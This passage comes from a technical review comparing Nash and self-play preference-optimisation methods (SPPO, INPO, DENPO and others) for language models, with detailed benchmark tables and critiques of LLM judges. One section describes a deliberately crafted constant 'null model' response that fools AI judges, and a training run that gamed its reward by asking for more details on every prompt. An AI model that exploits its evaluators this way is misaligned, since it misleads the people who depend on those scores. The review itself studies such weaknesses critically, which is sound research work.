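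The LC win rate is meant to correct for this. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi et al., 2024) fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdict from three terms: which model wrote the answer, how much its length differs from the baseline's, and how hard the instruction is. It then sets the length term to zero and recalculates the win rate, as if both answers were equally long.

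This removes much of the effect of length, but not all of it. When Dubois and colleagues prompted a GPT-4 Turbo model to be concise or detailed, its raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, and its LC win rate from 41.9% to 51.6%. Changing the prompt could therefore shift the LC win rate by almost ten points. That is more than DNO's lead over offline DPO in the original study (3.1 points) or for Llama in the re-implementation (8.3 points), but less than its lead for Mistral (11.4 points).

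Length control also gives strange results in the re-implementation. The untrained Llama model and the offline DPO model wrote answers of almost the same average length, but against GPT-4-0613, length control lowered the untrained model's win rate by 12.6 points and raised the DPO model's by 12.3. Offline DPO looks harmful against this opponent before the adjustment and better than two iterations of DNO after it.

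One possible reason is that the regression estimates a separate effect of length for each model. If a model's longest answers lose especially often, perhaps because they ramble or stop at the length limit, the regression can attribute those losses to length and remove them. That would also explain why the full DNO version in the ablations gained from length control despite having the longest answers. Dubois and colleagues anticipated a similar problem with answers that a developer cuts short on purpose, and added a mild constraint to limit it. Tsai and colleagues say they haven't validated the adjustment for answers as long as theirs.

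The LC win rate has a 0.98 rank correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena, up from 0.94 without the length adjustment. Dubois and colleagues calculated this across 38 models, ranging from weak to very strong. A benchmark can rank such a varied group well and still be unreliable for comparing two versions of one model that differ by a few points. The correlation also applies to the standard judge and baseline, neither of which Tsai and colleagues used.

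### A constant answer that beats GPT-4 Turbo

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) provides the clearest evidence that AI judges are exploitable. Its "null model" answers every instruction with the same response, designed to fool the judge. It achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, 83.0 on Arena-Hard and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench. Length control does not prevent answers from manipulating the judge by means other than length.

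This was a deliberate attack, so it doesn't show that DNO or any other method exploits the judge. But ordinary training can also produce exploits, as in the Stackelberg run where the model answered every prompt with a request for more details. Reading a sample of responses would reveal such an extreme case, but not a pattern that adds a few points to every answer's score.

An AI judge can still usefully compare two training methods if its biases affect both equally. For that, both models would need to learn from the same teacher's answers and the same source of labels, and to write responses of similar length. The re-implementation's comparison of DNO with offline DPO meets none of these conditions.

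## Changing only the preference model or only the objective

The DNO comparisons changed the training data, the teacher and the update schedule together. A few other experiments changed one part at a time. Most of them use Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO), which accepts any preference model, so researchers can swap the model and keep the rest of the training setup fixed. SPPO is a different method from SPO, which Swamy and colleagues tested on simulated robots.

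### How SPPO updates a policy

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, start from the same ideal update as DNO. In logarithms, it is

log(π_(t+1)(y)/π_t(y)) = η·P(y preferred to π_t) − log Z,

where η plays the role of DNO's 1/λ and Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1. DPO and IPO get rid of Z by subtracting one response's equation from another's. SPPO instead replaces log Z with the constant η/2 and fits each response separately, with the squared loss

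(log(π(y)/π_t(y)) − η·(P̂(y) − 1/2))².

P̂(y) is an estimate of how often y beats the current policy's responses. The policy generates K responses to a prompt, and a preference model compares every pair. P̂(y) is y's average result, counting its comparison with itself as half a win.

Suppose K = 5 and the best response beats the other four 80%, 70%, 70% and 60% of the time. Its P̂ is (0.5 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.7 + 0.6)/5 = 0.66. With η = 1, the target for its log-ratio is 0.16, which means making it 17% more likely. If the worst response has a P̂ of 0.36, its target is −0.14, which means making it 13% less likely.

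Wu and colleagues used η = 1,000, which makes these targets +160 and −140, values that are mostly unreachable. If the five responses were the only ones possible and started out equally likely, raising the best one's probability to 1 would give it a log-ratio of only log 5, or about 1.6. In practice, the loss pushes each response's probability up or down roughly in proportion to P̂ − 1/2, and training stops long before the policy gets near the targets. Wu and colleagues describe SPPO as a variant of policy-gradient training with the win rate as the reward.

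SPPO's squared loss gives each response its own target, which is positive for a response that wins more than half the time. This is useful because the DPO and IPO losses depend only on the gap between the preferred and rejected responses, so training can reduce them by making both responses less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls further.

### SPPO against DPO and IPO

Wu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct for three iterations, using a different third of about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts each time. PairRM, the small pairwise model from 2023, supplied all the preferences. The policy wrote five responses per prompt, and training kept only those PairRM scored highest and lowest. The DPO and IPO baselines followed the same procedure with a different loss. The table also includes a model from Snorkel AI, which had run three rounds of DPO with the same starting model,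 prompts and preference model.

| Training | LC win rate, iteration 1 | LC win rate, iteration 3 | Raw win rate, iteration 3 | Average length in characters | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 17.1% | 17.1% | 14.7% | 1,676 | 41.9% |
| SPPO | 24.8% | 28.5% | 31.0% | 2,163 | 42.7% |
| DPO, run by Wu and colleagues | 23.8% | 22.3% | 23.4% | 2,189 | 32.3% |
| IPO, run by Wu and colleagues | 23.8% | 20.1% | 22.5% | 2,760 | 37.5% |
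| DPO, run by Snorkel AI | – | 26.4% | 30.2% | 2,736 | 36.8% |

SPPO leads the in-house DPO run by 6.2 points of LC win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, but it leads Snorkel's DPO by only 2.1 points, and by 0.8 on the raw win rate. The two DPO runs differ by 4.1 points, so who ran DPO and with what settings mattered more than the choice between SPPO and Snorkel's DPO. Snorkel's model also achieves about four fifths of SPPO's gain over the starting model.

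On other benchmarks, SPPO beat Snorkel's model on Arena-Hard (23.3 to 20.7) and scored about the same on MT-Bench (7.59 to 7.58). The math scores are better evidence for the new loss, because SPPO preserved the starting model's accuracy on GSM8K while all three DPO and IPO runs lost 4 to 10 points.

SPPO's advantage under GPT-4 Turbo is hard to credit to a better equilibrium. PairRM defined the game that both methods were trying to solve, and IPO beat SPPO when PairRM judged the final models. Wu and colleagues think IPO exploited PairRM's bias toward long answers, which is plausible given how long IPO's answers became. If so, SPPO did better under GPT-4 Turbo because it followed PairRM less closely.

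An ablation also suggests that measuring win rates against several opponents made little difference. Wu and colleagues re-ran SPPO using only PairRM's verdict between the two selected responses to estimate P̂. The LC win rate was 28.3%, against 28.5% with all five, though the raw win rate fell from 31.0% to 28.2%. A single comparison can't contain a cycle, so most of SPPO's gain survives without any information about one. (PairRM still used all five responses to select the pair.)

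Later work has mostly accepted these numbers without retesting them. *S-SPPO* (2026) reports higher win rates than SPPO with the same preference model, but it copies SPPO's scores from Wu and colleagues instead of retraining the baseline. The two DPO runs differed so much that copied scores are a shaky basis for comparison.

### GPM in place of a BT model

Every method in those runs used preferences from PairRM, so the runs compare only the losses. Zhang and colleagues instead kept the loss fixed and changed the preference model. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with SPPO, using preferences from either a BT model or a GPM, which represents responses as vectors. These are the AlpacaEval 2.0 results after three iterations, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

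| Preference model | LC win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| BT, 2 billion parameters | 40.0% | 42.1% | 2,136 |
| GPM, 2 billion parameters | 36.1% | 45.6% | 2,498 |
| BT, 8 billion parameters | 42.6% | 40.9% | 1,948 |
| GPM, 8 billion parameters | 39.5% | 41.6% | 2,385 |

Under this judge, the paper has 12 comparisons between GPM and the BT model, counting every iteration, both model sizes and a second training algorithm. GPM has the higher raw win rate and the longer answers in all 12, but the BT model has the higher length-controlled (LC) win rate in 10.

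Zhang and colleagues emphasise the raw win rates. They suggest that GPM may recognise the value of comprehensive answers better, which would make the policy write more. A simpler possibility is that GPM learned a stronger length bias from the same data. When they normalised for length during training, the LC win rates after one iteration were 45.6% with GPM and 45.5% with BT, so GPM's lead disappeared there too. A general preference model may well help on some prompts, but these results don't show it.

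### BT, GPM and HRC under the same algorithm

Huang and colleagues ran the most complete test of the preference model. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with SPPO for three iterations and changed only the source of the preferences: a BT model, a four-coordinate GPM, or HRC, which adds an ordinary score to GPM's vectors. They built each preference model on both Gemma-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They also tested HRC with a new algorithm, Dynamic SPPO (DSPPO).

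GPT-4o-mini judged AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 Turbo judged Arena-Hard, and GPT-4 graded MT-Bench. The paper reports one score per configuration and no repeat runs. Each cell below lists the scores after iterations 1, 2 and 3.

| Preference model and algorithm | AlpacaEval LC win rate (%) | Arena-Hard win rate (%) | MT-Bench | Final average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 33.1 | 29.9 | 8.07 | 2,106 |
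| Gemma-2B BT, SPPO | 37.4 / 38.8 / 40.1 | 32.9 / 37.8 / 40.9 | 8.00 / 7.98 / 8.08 | 2,049 |
| Gemma-2B GPM, SPPO | 35.9 / 40.4 / 40.3 | 31.5 / 39.7 / 42.1 | 8.21 / 7.98 / 7.70 | 2,168 |
| Gemma-2B HRC, SPPO | 39.7 / 40.8 / 43.0 | 39.3 / 42.0 / 43.6 | 8.21 / 8.18 / 8.11 | 2,191 |
| Gemma-2B HRC, DSPPO | 40.3 / 40.5 / 44.8 | 36.7 / 41.2 / 46.8 | 8.11 / 8.29 / 8.24 | 2,111 |
| Llama-8B BT, SPPO | 38.9 / 38.2 / 40.6 | 35.2 / 40.9 / 43.7 | 8.25 / 8.16 / 7.99 | 2,165 |
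| Llama-8B GPM, SPPO | 38.9 / 39.1 / 41.1 | 31.6 / 34.4 / 41.2 | 7.90 / 8.36 / 7.55 | 2,210 |
| Llama-8B HRC, SPPO | 38.6 / 40.4 / 40.6 | 34.1 / 41.4 / 44.6 | 7.78 / 8.42 / 8.21 | 2,245 |
| Llama-8B HRC, DSPPO | 39.8 / 40.7 / 41.9 | 34.4 / 45.5 / 44.7 | 8.11 / 8.14 / 7.86 | 2,171 |

GPM again has no consistent advantage over BT. On Arena-Hard, it scores 1.2 points higher than BT with the small preference model and 2.5 points lower with the large one.

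HRC does better, but the paper's headline figure of 46.8% on Arena-Hard reflects both a new preference model and a new algorithm. The next table splits each final score into SPPO's score with a BT model, the change from replacing BT with HRC, and the change from replacing SPPO with DSPPO.

| Source of the gain, in percentage points | AlpacaEval LC, Gemma-2B | Arena-Hard, Gemma-2B | AlpacaEval LC, Llama-8B | Arena-Hard, Llama-8B |
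|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO with a BT model | 7.0 | 11.0 | 7.4 | 13.8 |
| Replacing BT with HRC | 2.9 | 2.7 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Replacing SPPO with DSPPO | 1.8 | 3.2 | 1.3 | 0.1 |

The BT model accounts for 60% to 93% of the total gain, and HRC for 1% to 25%. HRC's contribution nearly disappears with the larger preference model, which a developer would be more likely to use. On Arena-Hard, moving from the 2-billion-parameter BT model to the 8-billion-parameter one adds 2.8 points, about as much as switching from BT to HRC at 2 billion parameters.

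Even the larger HRC gains are close to the noise level. Arena-Hard has 500 prompts, so each score has a standard error of roughly 2 points, not counting variation between training runs. With Gemma-2B, HRC led BT after every iteration on both AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. This is encouraging, but each iteration starts from the previous one's policy, so a lucky first iteration could also raise the later scores.

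Huang and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-4o-mini, more carefully than most. A human annotator agreed with it on 88% of 500 pairs, and GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini ranked the final policies in the same order: BT, then GPM, then HRC with DSPPO. These checks make judge error a less likely explanation for the ranking, but they use the same trained policies, so they can't detect a lucky training run. They also leave out HRC with plain SPPO, the one policy needed to separate the effect of the preference model from that of the algorithm.

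### What Dynamic SPPO changes

DSPPO changes the mix of HRC's two components as training proceeds. Write s_T for the difference in ordinary scores and s_C for the vector term, which is meant to capture cycles. At iteration t, the log-odds are

(1 + λ/√t)·s_T + (1 − λ/√t)·s_C.

Huang and colleagues set λ = 1 in the main runs, which gives the score weights of 2, 1.71 and 1.58 over the three iterations and the vector term weights of 0, 0.29 and 0.42. The first iteration is therefore SPPO with a scalar model whose score differences are doubled. In the later two, the vector term stays below half its normal weight.

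Huang and colleagues describe this as a curriculum, in which the policy learns general quality first and subtler preferences later. A more mundane explanation is that the multipliers give the policy a stronger push in each iteration. Doubling a score difference of 1, for example, raises the predicted preference from 73% to 88%. Running the BT model with the same multipliers would have tested this, but the paper doesn't include that run.

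Huang and colleagues tried extreme values of λ with the Llama-8B preference model. At λ = 2, the vector term has a negative weight in all three iterations, so training rewards the opposite of that term's preferences. The LC win rate was still 40.2%, compared with 40.6% for ordinary SPPO with either HRC or BT. If real cycles had been driving HRC's results, reversing them should have lowered the win rate more.

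At λ = −2, the ordinary score has a negative weight, but the policy still reached 37.3%, 4 points above the starting model. The vector term must therefore have contained much information about which responses were better overall. This fits the earlier finding that its vectors don't average to zero, which lets the term rank responses as a score would. These are single runs, but neither result strongly supports the idea that HRC helps by representing cycles.

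### Win rates or log-odds as the reward

The second algorithm that Zhang and colleagues tested, General Preference Optimization (GPO), allows a similar comparison of objectives. GPO is SPPO with average log-odds in place of average win rates. With a BT model, a response's average log-odds against the sampled responses equal its score minus their average score, so GPO becomes ordinary reward training with a reference policy that is updated after each iteration. SPPO with the same BT model optimizes the Nash objective on BT scores, so the two runs differ only in the quantity being rewarded.

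| LC win rate with a BT preference model | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters, win rates (SPPO) | 32.0% | 36.0% | 40.0% |
| 2 billion parameters, log-odds (GPO) | 34.0% | 38.9% | 42.2% |
| 8 billion parameters, win rates (SPPO) | 32.2% | 39.8% | 42.6% |
| 8 billion parameters, log-odds (GPO) | 36.3% | 41.8% | 40.4% |

Log-odds do better in five of the six comparisons, so the Nash objective shows no advantage here. Step size could explain this, since log-odds produce larger policy updates than win rates do at the same penalty. A method that takes bigger steps would improve faster at first and might then overshoot, as GPO seems to do with the larger preference model.

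Zhang and Ranganath's framework in *Preference learning made easy* (2025) makes the RLHF and Nash learning objectives look much more alike. They define win-rate optimisation as maximising the average of h(P(y preferred to y')) against a chosen opponent, where h is any increasing function. This family of objectives is much like the one Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues defined. RLHF is the case where h is the log-odds and the preference model is BT. Nash learning uses the plain win rate and trains the opponent as well.

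DPO, the IPO loss and supervised training on preferred responses don't meet the definition, because a lower loss doesn't guarantee a higher win rate. A DPO update can improve the model's ranking of two responses in the dataset while shifting probability towards bad responses outside it. On this view, RLHF and Nash methods share a theoretical advantage over DPO that doesn't depend on whether they assume BT.

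Zhang and Ranganath then tested how much of that advantage remains in practice. They started from Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, and used Anthropic's Helpfulness and Harmlessness data (HH) and OpenAssistant (OASST). For each dataset they trained an "oracle" judge, relabelled the comparisons with it, and used it to score the final policies. The preferences for training came from a BT reward model, a pairwise model or the oracle. They used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train a policy for each combination of preference source, h (three choices) and KL penalty (four values).

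The experiment varies the preference model and the objective separately, but it doesn't test Nash training because the opponent was always the starting model. The table gives the best win rate over the starting model among the four KL penalties. RLHF is the combination of the Bradley-Terry (BT) model and the log-odds objective.

| Source of preferences | HH, log-odds | HH, win rate | OASST, log-odds | OASST, win rate |
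|---|---|---|---|---|
| BT reward model | 70.5% | 69.9% | 66.7% | 62.0% |
| Pairwise model | 69.2% | 69.9% | 65.1% | 64.9% |
| Oracle judge | 55.1% | 68.4% | 53.7% | 66.7% |

No alternative beat RLHF on either dataset. On HH, the pairwise model predicted the oracle's labels more accurately than the BT model (85.2% versus 81.4%), but the policies trained with it were no better. Even using the oracle itself, which makes no errors by construction, didn't help. With log-odds, the oracle did much worse, perhaps because near-certain preferences produce extreme log-odds that make PPO unstable. RLHF also had a practical advantage because it could leave out the opponent's score, while the other versions had to estimate each reward from a single sampled opponent.

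Win rates in the experiments did not rise steadily as the KL penalty weakened, although in theory all these methods should do better with a weaker penalty. RLHF on HH scored 70.5%, 63.9%, 69.4% and 54.6% as the penalty increased from 0.001 to 1. Three other HH runs have identical win rates and error estimates, which might mean that they collapsed to the same few responses.

How far PPO reduced its training loss predicted the win rate (p < 0.0001), while the choice of preference model, h and KL penalty had no statistically significant effect. There could still be small effects, which would be hard to detect among such erratic runs. The link with training loss is partly expected, since a run that fails to optimise its objective has little chance of winning. Still, Zhang and Ranganath's advice to train each method with several random seeds is sound. None of the SPPO comparisons reports doing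 so, and their gains of two or three points from a new preference model or loss are well within what a difficult optimisation could produce by chance.

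## Iterative Nash Policy Optimization and its successors

SPPO estimates how often each response beats the current policy, which takes several comparisons per response. *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) introduced INPO, which skips that estimate and needs only a label for which response in a pair won. Later papers on Nash methods often use INPO as a baseline. Its reported gains over DPO are larger than those of DNO or SPPO, and most of the gain remains when the preferences come from an ordinary BT reward model.

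### Self-play in small steps

The simplest form of self-play replaces the policy in each round with the best reply to the previous one. This never converges when preferences form a cycle. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, a policy that always gives A is replaced by one that always gives C, then by one that always gives B, and then by the original policy.

INPO avoids this by limiting the change in each round. If π_t is the current policy, the next one maximises

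the average of P(y preferred to π_t) − τ·log(π_t(y)/π_ref(y)) over responses drawn from π, minus λ·KL(π, π_t).

As in DNO, λ keeps the new policy close to π_t, so a smaller λ means bigger steps. The log-ratio term adds a pull towards the reference policy. The solution is

π_(t+1)(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1 − τ/λ) · π_ref(y)^(τ/λ) · exp(P(y preferred to π_t)/λ).

Nash-MD has the same formula, except that the opponent in the exponent is a mixture of the current and reference policies.

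This update is a form of online mirror descent, a no-regret algorithm. Regret is the extra payoff a player would have earned by using the best single policy from the start. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the average of all the policies approaches the Nash policy. Zhang and colleagues prove this for INPO and show that the last policy can also converge because of the KL penalty.

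The guarantee is almost uninformative about real training runs, though. With a constant λ, the bound on the KL divergence between the Nash policy and the trained one levels off at 8C²/(λτ), where C is at least 1. The experiments used λ = 0.005 and τ = λ/3, so the bound never falls below 960,000. Zhou and colleagues also point out that the proof assumes the policy stays within a fixed distance of the reference policy, which the INPO paper doesn't verify.

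### Learning from one verdict per pair

The update determines how far training should move any two responses apart. Let h(y, y') be log(π(y)/π(y')) minus the same log-ratio under the anchor π_t^(1 − τ/λ)·π_ref^(τ/λ). For the ideal next policy,

h(y, y') = [P(y preferred to π_t) − P(y' preferred to π_t)]/λ.

INPO replaces the right-hand side with a constant. The current policy writes two responses, the preference source picks a winner, and training minimises

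(h(winner, loser) − 1/(2λ))².

This works because each response's opponent is a random draw from π_t. A response that beats π_t 80% of the time wins 80% of its pairs and loses 20%, so its average target is (0.8 − 0.2)/(2λ), or 0.3/λ. A response with a 30% win rate has an average target of −0.2/λ. The difference is 0.5/λ, as the formula for h requires, so the method doesn't need to estimate either win rate.

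The experiments depart from this derivation because training used only the best and worst of the eight responses the policy generated for each prompt. The best response therefore never appears in a losing pair that would offset its wins. For these pairs, the fixed target of 1/(2λ) is correct only if the two responses' win rates differ by exactly 50 percentage points. As a result, training pushes two nearly equal responses as far apart as two very different ones.

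In practice, INPO is close to IPO. If τ = λ, the anchor is the reference policy, and each round runs IPO on fresh samples. With the published settings, the anchor weights the current policy twice as heavily as the reference policy.

### INPO against iterative DPO and SPPO

Zhang and colleagues started from a supervised version of Llama 3 8B and trained for three rounds on new prompts. They ran INPO and iterative DPO, which repeats DPO on fresh samples, each with a BT reward model and with a pairwise preference model. SPPO used only the pairwise model. GPT-4 Turbo judged the AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard answers.

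| Training | Preference source | AlpacaEval 2.0 LC win rate | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 16.0% | 10.2% | 7.52 |
| Iterative DPO | BT reward model | 28.3% | 24.2% | 8.22 |
| Iterative DPO | Pairwise model | 28.5% | 29.6% | 8.29 |
| SPPO | Pairwise model | 32.8% | 29.2% | 8.26 |
| INPO | BT reward model | 37.6% | 34.7% | 8.27 |
| INPO | Pairwise model | 42.6% | 37.8% | 8.43 |

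With the BT reward model, switching from DPO to INPO added 9.3 points on AlpacaEval and 10.5 on Arena-Hard. Replacing the reward model with the pairwise model added 0.2 points on AlpacaEval and 5.4 on Arena-Hard for DPO, and 5.0 and 3.1 for INPO. The switch from DPO to INPO therefore accounts for about two thirds of the 14.3-point AlpacaEval gain between DPO with the reward model and INPO with the pairwise model.

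Zhang and colleagues take the pairwise model's advantage as evidence for dropping the BT assumption. But the pairwise model could also be a more accurate judge, since pairwise models had beaten BT reward models on RewardBench. Each prompt contributed only one training pair, so the data for a single prompt couldn't contain a preference cycle. If the top responses formed a cycle, the "best" response chosen by the knockout tournament would have depended partly on which responses were paired.

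INPO's lead shrank when training started from Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had already been through preference training. With the pairwise model, INPO scored 41.8% on AlpacaEval, compared with 39.2% for SPPO and 35.4% for iterative DPO. On Arena-Hard, it scored 42.5%, compared with 37.9% for SPPO and 37.1% for iterative DPO.

The differences between methods were small on six academic benchmarks. The supervised model averaged 55.5 before further training, which raised the average to 58.8 with iterative DPO, 59.5 with SPPO and 60.0 with INPO. INPO's lead over DPO came from IFEval (41.6 against 37.3) and TruthfulQA (64.9 against 60.7), which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. INPO was slightly behind on GSM8K and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. When training started from the Instruct model, INPO barely changed the average (from 57.8 to 57.9), but the IFEval score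 fell from 47.6 to 42.6.

Regularization towards the reference policy contributed little. Removing it by setting τ to zero lowered the AlpacaEval score by 1.0 point with the pairwise model and 2.2 points with the reward model.

### Optimistic, magnetic, extragradient and multiplayer variants

**Optimistic Nash Policy Optimization (ONPO)**, from a 2025 follow-up by Zhang and colleagues, uses the last round's win rates to predict the next round's. Each round trains an auxiliary policy on the new comparisons, then trains the main policy on the same comparisons, starting from the auxiliary policy, so the latest round counts twice. The paper proves that the duality gap of the average policy is at most 4√D/T after T rounds, where D is the largest possible KL divergence from the starting policy. If D = 100, this bound is uninformative for the first 40 rounds, because the gap can't exceed 1. The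 theorem also requires a step size of at most 1/2, but the experiments used values between 67 and 200. Starting from Mistral 7B Instruct, ONPO scored 42.8% on AlpacaEval, against 35.3% for INPO and 32.0% for iterative DPO. Starting from a supervised Llama 3 model, the scores were 48.6%, 44.2% and 28.3%, but INPO was slightly ahead on Arena-Hard (37.0% to 36.4%). Zhang and colleagues say the AlpacaEval results agree with the improved bound, but the second training pass is a simpler explanation.

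In *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (MPO), Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) periodically replace the reference policy with the current one. This leads to the equilibrium of the original game if each stage runs long enough, whereas a fixed reference policy leads to the equilibrium of the penalised game. In a safety experiment with Gemma 2B, GPT-4o preferred the final model to the starting one 79.5% of the time and the starting one 9.6% of the time. Without self-play, those figures were 30.1% and 15.7%. With Llama 3 8B, MPO outscored PPO and iterative DPO on MixEval-Hard, which combines real user queries with questions from existing benchmarks. The two baselines used a BT reward model that was about as accurate on RewardBench as MPO's pairwise model, so a more accurate preference model is unlikely to explain the gap. Wang and colleagues didn't test INPO. Zhou and colleagues compared MPO with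 plain online mirror descent, the update underlying INPO, and MPO won 53% to 55% of the time.

EGPO, the extragradient method of Zhou and colleagues, takes a trial step, measures win rates against the resulting policy, then goes back and uses those win rates for the real step. In theory, the distance to the KL-penalised equilibrium shrinks by a constant factor each round. In simulated games, EGPO's advantage was largest with a weak KL penalty, and mirror descent was nearly as fast with a strong one. On the language-model task, EGPO's best checkpoints beat the reference policy about 77% of the time, compared with 72% to 73% for mirror descent, and won 56% to 58% of direct comparisons with mirror descent. Zhou and colleagues treated mirror descent as a stand-in for INPO and didn't include DPO.

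*Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (MNPO; Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single opponent with several, such as earlier versions of the policy. Each update rewards a response for its average win rate against all of them. This average equals the win rate against one opponent that picks among them at random, so the change is smaller than it may seem. If the only opponent is the current policy, the loss reduces to INPO's without the reference policy. Another version uses several preference sources at once, but has no convergence guarantee. Wu and colleagues report that MNPO consistently outperformed earlier Nash methods on instruction-following benchmarks.

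### Which model supplied the preferences

All these papers use cyclic preferences to motivate their methods, but not all of them used a source of training preferences that could produce a cycle. The last row of the table covers DENPO, a newer method.

| Method | Source of preferences in the language-model experiments | Type of source | Main judge of the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Two models built on Llama 3 | BT reward model in some runs, pairwise model in others | GPT-4 Turbo |
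| ONPO | The same pairwise model as INPO | Pairwise model | GPT-4 Turbo |
| MPO | Models built on Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B | Pairwise models (BT reward model for PPO and DPO) | A safety cost model, GPT-4o and benchmarks |
| EGPO | Gemma 2 2B, fine-tuned on public preference data | Classifier, treated as a general preference model | The same classifier |
| DENPO | Skywork-Reward-V2, built on Llama 3.1 8B | BT reward model | GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4 Turbo |

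Even with a pairwise preference source, cycles may not have affected training. Whether they did depends on how often the source produced cycles among the sampled responses and whether those cycles remained after the training pairs were selected.

### Nash training on a BT reward model

Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* that if the reference policy almost never produces a good response, INPO may never sample it during training and so can't learn that it is good. They construct a case in which the number of samples INPO needs grows like e^(1/(4τ)), which is more than 10^43 at τ = 0.0025. This is a worst case, and INPO's quick gains in practice suggest that ordinary prompts are very different.

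Their practical method, DENPO (Direct Exploratory Nash Preference Optimization), makes three main changes:

- One response in each pair comes from a recent policy and the other from a separate "explorer" model.
- Four more responses from the current policy serve as opponents for both. The training target is the difference between the two estimated win rates, divided by λ.
- An extra term raises the likelihood of the model's own recent responses, which keeps each update closer to the previous policy.

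The theory requires an explorer that seeks out the least understood opponents. The much simpler explorer used in practice learns to favour responses whose probability rose most in the last update, so it mainly continues or repeats that update rather than searching for an opponent that can beat the current policy.

The experiment compared DENPO with INPO and XPO. XPO is an online version of DPO that assumes the BT model and adds a term to encourage exploration by lowering the probability of responses the reference policy already gives. All three methods started from Llama 3 8B Instruct and trained for three rounds on 20,000 prompts per round. Nan and colleagues trained each configuration three times, and the table shows means and standard deviations across those runs.

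| Training | λ | AlpacaEval LC, judged by GPT-4o-mini | AlpacaEval LC, judged by GPT-4 Turbo | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 34.8% | 28.6% | 36.4% |
| XPO | – | 47.1 ± 1.5% | 40.8 ± 0.6% | 45.3 ± 2.6% |
| INPO | 0.0075 | 53.7 ± 0.4% | 45.8 ± 0.5% | 50.8 ± 1.9% |
| INPO | 0.00375 | 52.1 ± 2.6% | 44.2 ± 1.8% | 48.6 ± 2.0% |
| INPO | 0.001875 | 46.3 ± 2.9% | 39.6 ± 1.8% | 38.7 ± 2.4% |
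| INPO | 0.0009375 | 30.2 ± 2.4% | 26.8 ± 1.6% | 17.7 ± 5.4% |
| DENPO | 0.0075 | 52.0 ± 1.3% | 44.3 ± 0.8% | 50.7 ± 2.1% |
| DENPO | 0.00375 | 52.6 ± 3.1% | 45.5 ± 0.9% | 53.1 ± 2.2% |
| DENPO | 0.001875 | 57.6 ± 2.9% | 47.5 ± 2.1% | 51.4 ± 3.0% |
| DENPO | 0.0009375 | 58.3 ± 1.0% | 47.9 ± 1.5% | 55.1 ± 2.2% |

INPO beat the BT-based method by 6.6 points on AlpacaEval with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. DENPO did no better than INPO at the default λ, but it kept improving as the steps got larger, while INPO's performance collapsed. At the most aggressive setting, every INPO run ended up worse than the starting model.

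None of these gains can come from representing cyclic preferences, because Skywork-Reward-V2 gives each response a single score, so the responses to any prompt form a ranking. The judges may have had cyclic preferences, but the models never trained on them. The same argument applies to the 2024 INPO runs that used a BT reward model.

### What else could explain the gains

The penalised Nash policy can change the relative probability of two responses by a factor of at most exp(1/τ). At τ = 0.0025 this is e^400, so the limit hardly restricts the policy here. The fixed target of 1/(2λ) in INPO's loss matters more, because DPO has no such target.

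This target may also explain INPO's collapse. It is 67 at the default λ and 533 at the smallest. For a response of 512 tokens, the longest allowed in training, that is about 0.13 and 1.04 per token. A shift of 1.04 changes the relative probability of each token by a factor of 2.8 on average, which could easily ruin a fluent model. DENPO's targets can be twice as large, but they are zero when two responses do equally well against the four opponents. Its extra likelihood term may also prevent collapse. Nan and colleagues didn't add the three changes to INPO one at a time, so it is unclear which helped.

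The λ settings also differed in more than step size. The reference policy's weight in the anchor was one third at the default λ but two thirds at the other three, and τ fell fourfold between the first and last settings.

INPO drew all eight responses per prompt from the current policy. XPO drew eight from the current policy and eight from the reference policy, so half its samples came from a model that didn't improve. Comparisons with that weaker model may have provided little information, as in the Nash-MD run against a fixed opponent. An iterative DPO run on INPO's pairs would have separated the effect of the loss from that of the samples, but the study didn't include one.

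INPO and DENPO were each tuned over four values of λ, while XPO was run with only one setting. Changing λ alone moved INPO's AlpacaEval score by 23 points, more than three times its lead over XPO. Tuning was similarly uneven in the 2024 comparison, where Zhang and colleagues searched five values of λ for INPO but describe no such search for iterative DPO or SPPO, for which they followed published implementations. SPPO scored 32.8% in their paper and 38.5% in the ONPO paper, with the same pairwise model and a similar starting model. INPO rose only from 42.6% to 44.2%, so its lead over SPPO fell from 9.8 points to 5.7.

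DENPO takes nearly three times as many optimiser steps per round as INPO. To test whether this explains DENPO's lead, Nan and colleagues continued one INPO run to six rounds, which used about as much computing time as three rounds of DENPO. The extra rounds lowered INPO's AlpacaEval score to 45.6% and left its Arena-Hard score at 33.8%, below the starting model's. More computing time therefore doesn't explain the lead. The decline also shows that further rounds of Nash training can lower a model's scores from an outside judge, whether or not they bring it closer to the equilibrium.

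### How much scores vary between runs

The repeated runs give a rare estimate of how much chance affects these results. Pooled over the nine trained configurations, the standard deviation between runs of the same method was about 2.2 points on AlpacaEval with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and 1.4 with GPT-4 Turbo. If two methods are equally good and each has one run, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 3.1 points with GPT-4o-mini and 2.0 with GPT-4 Turbo.

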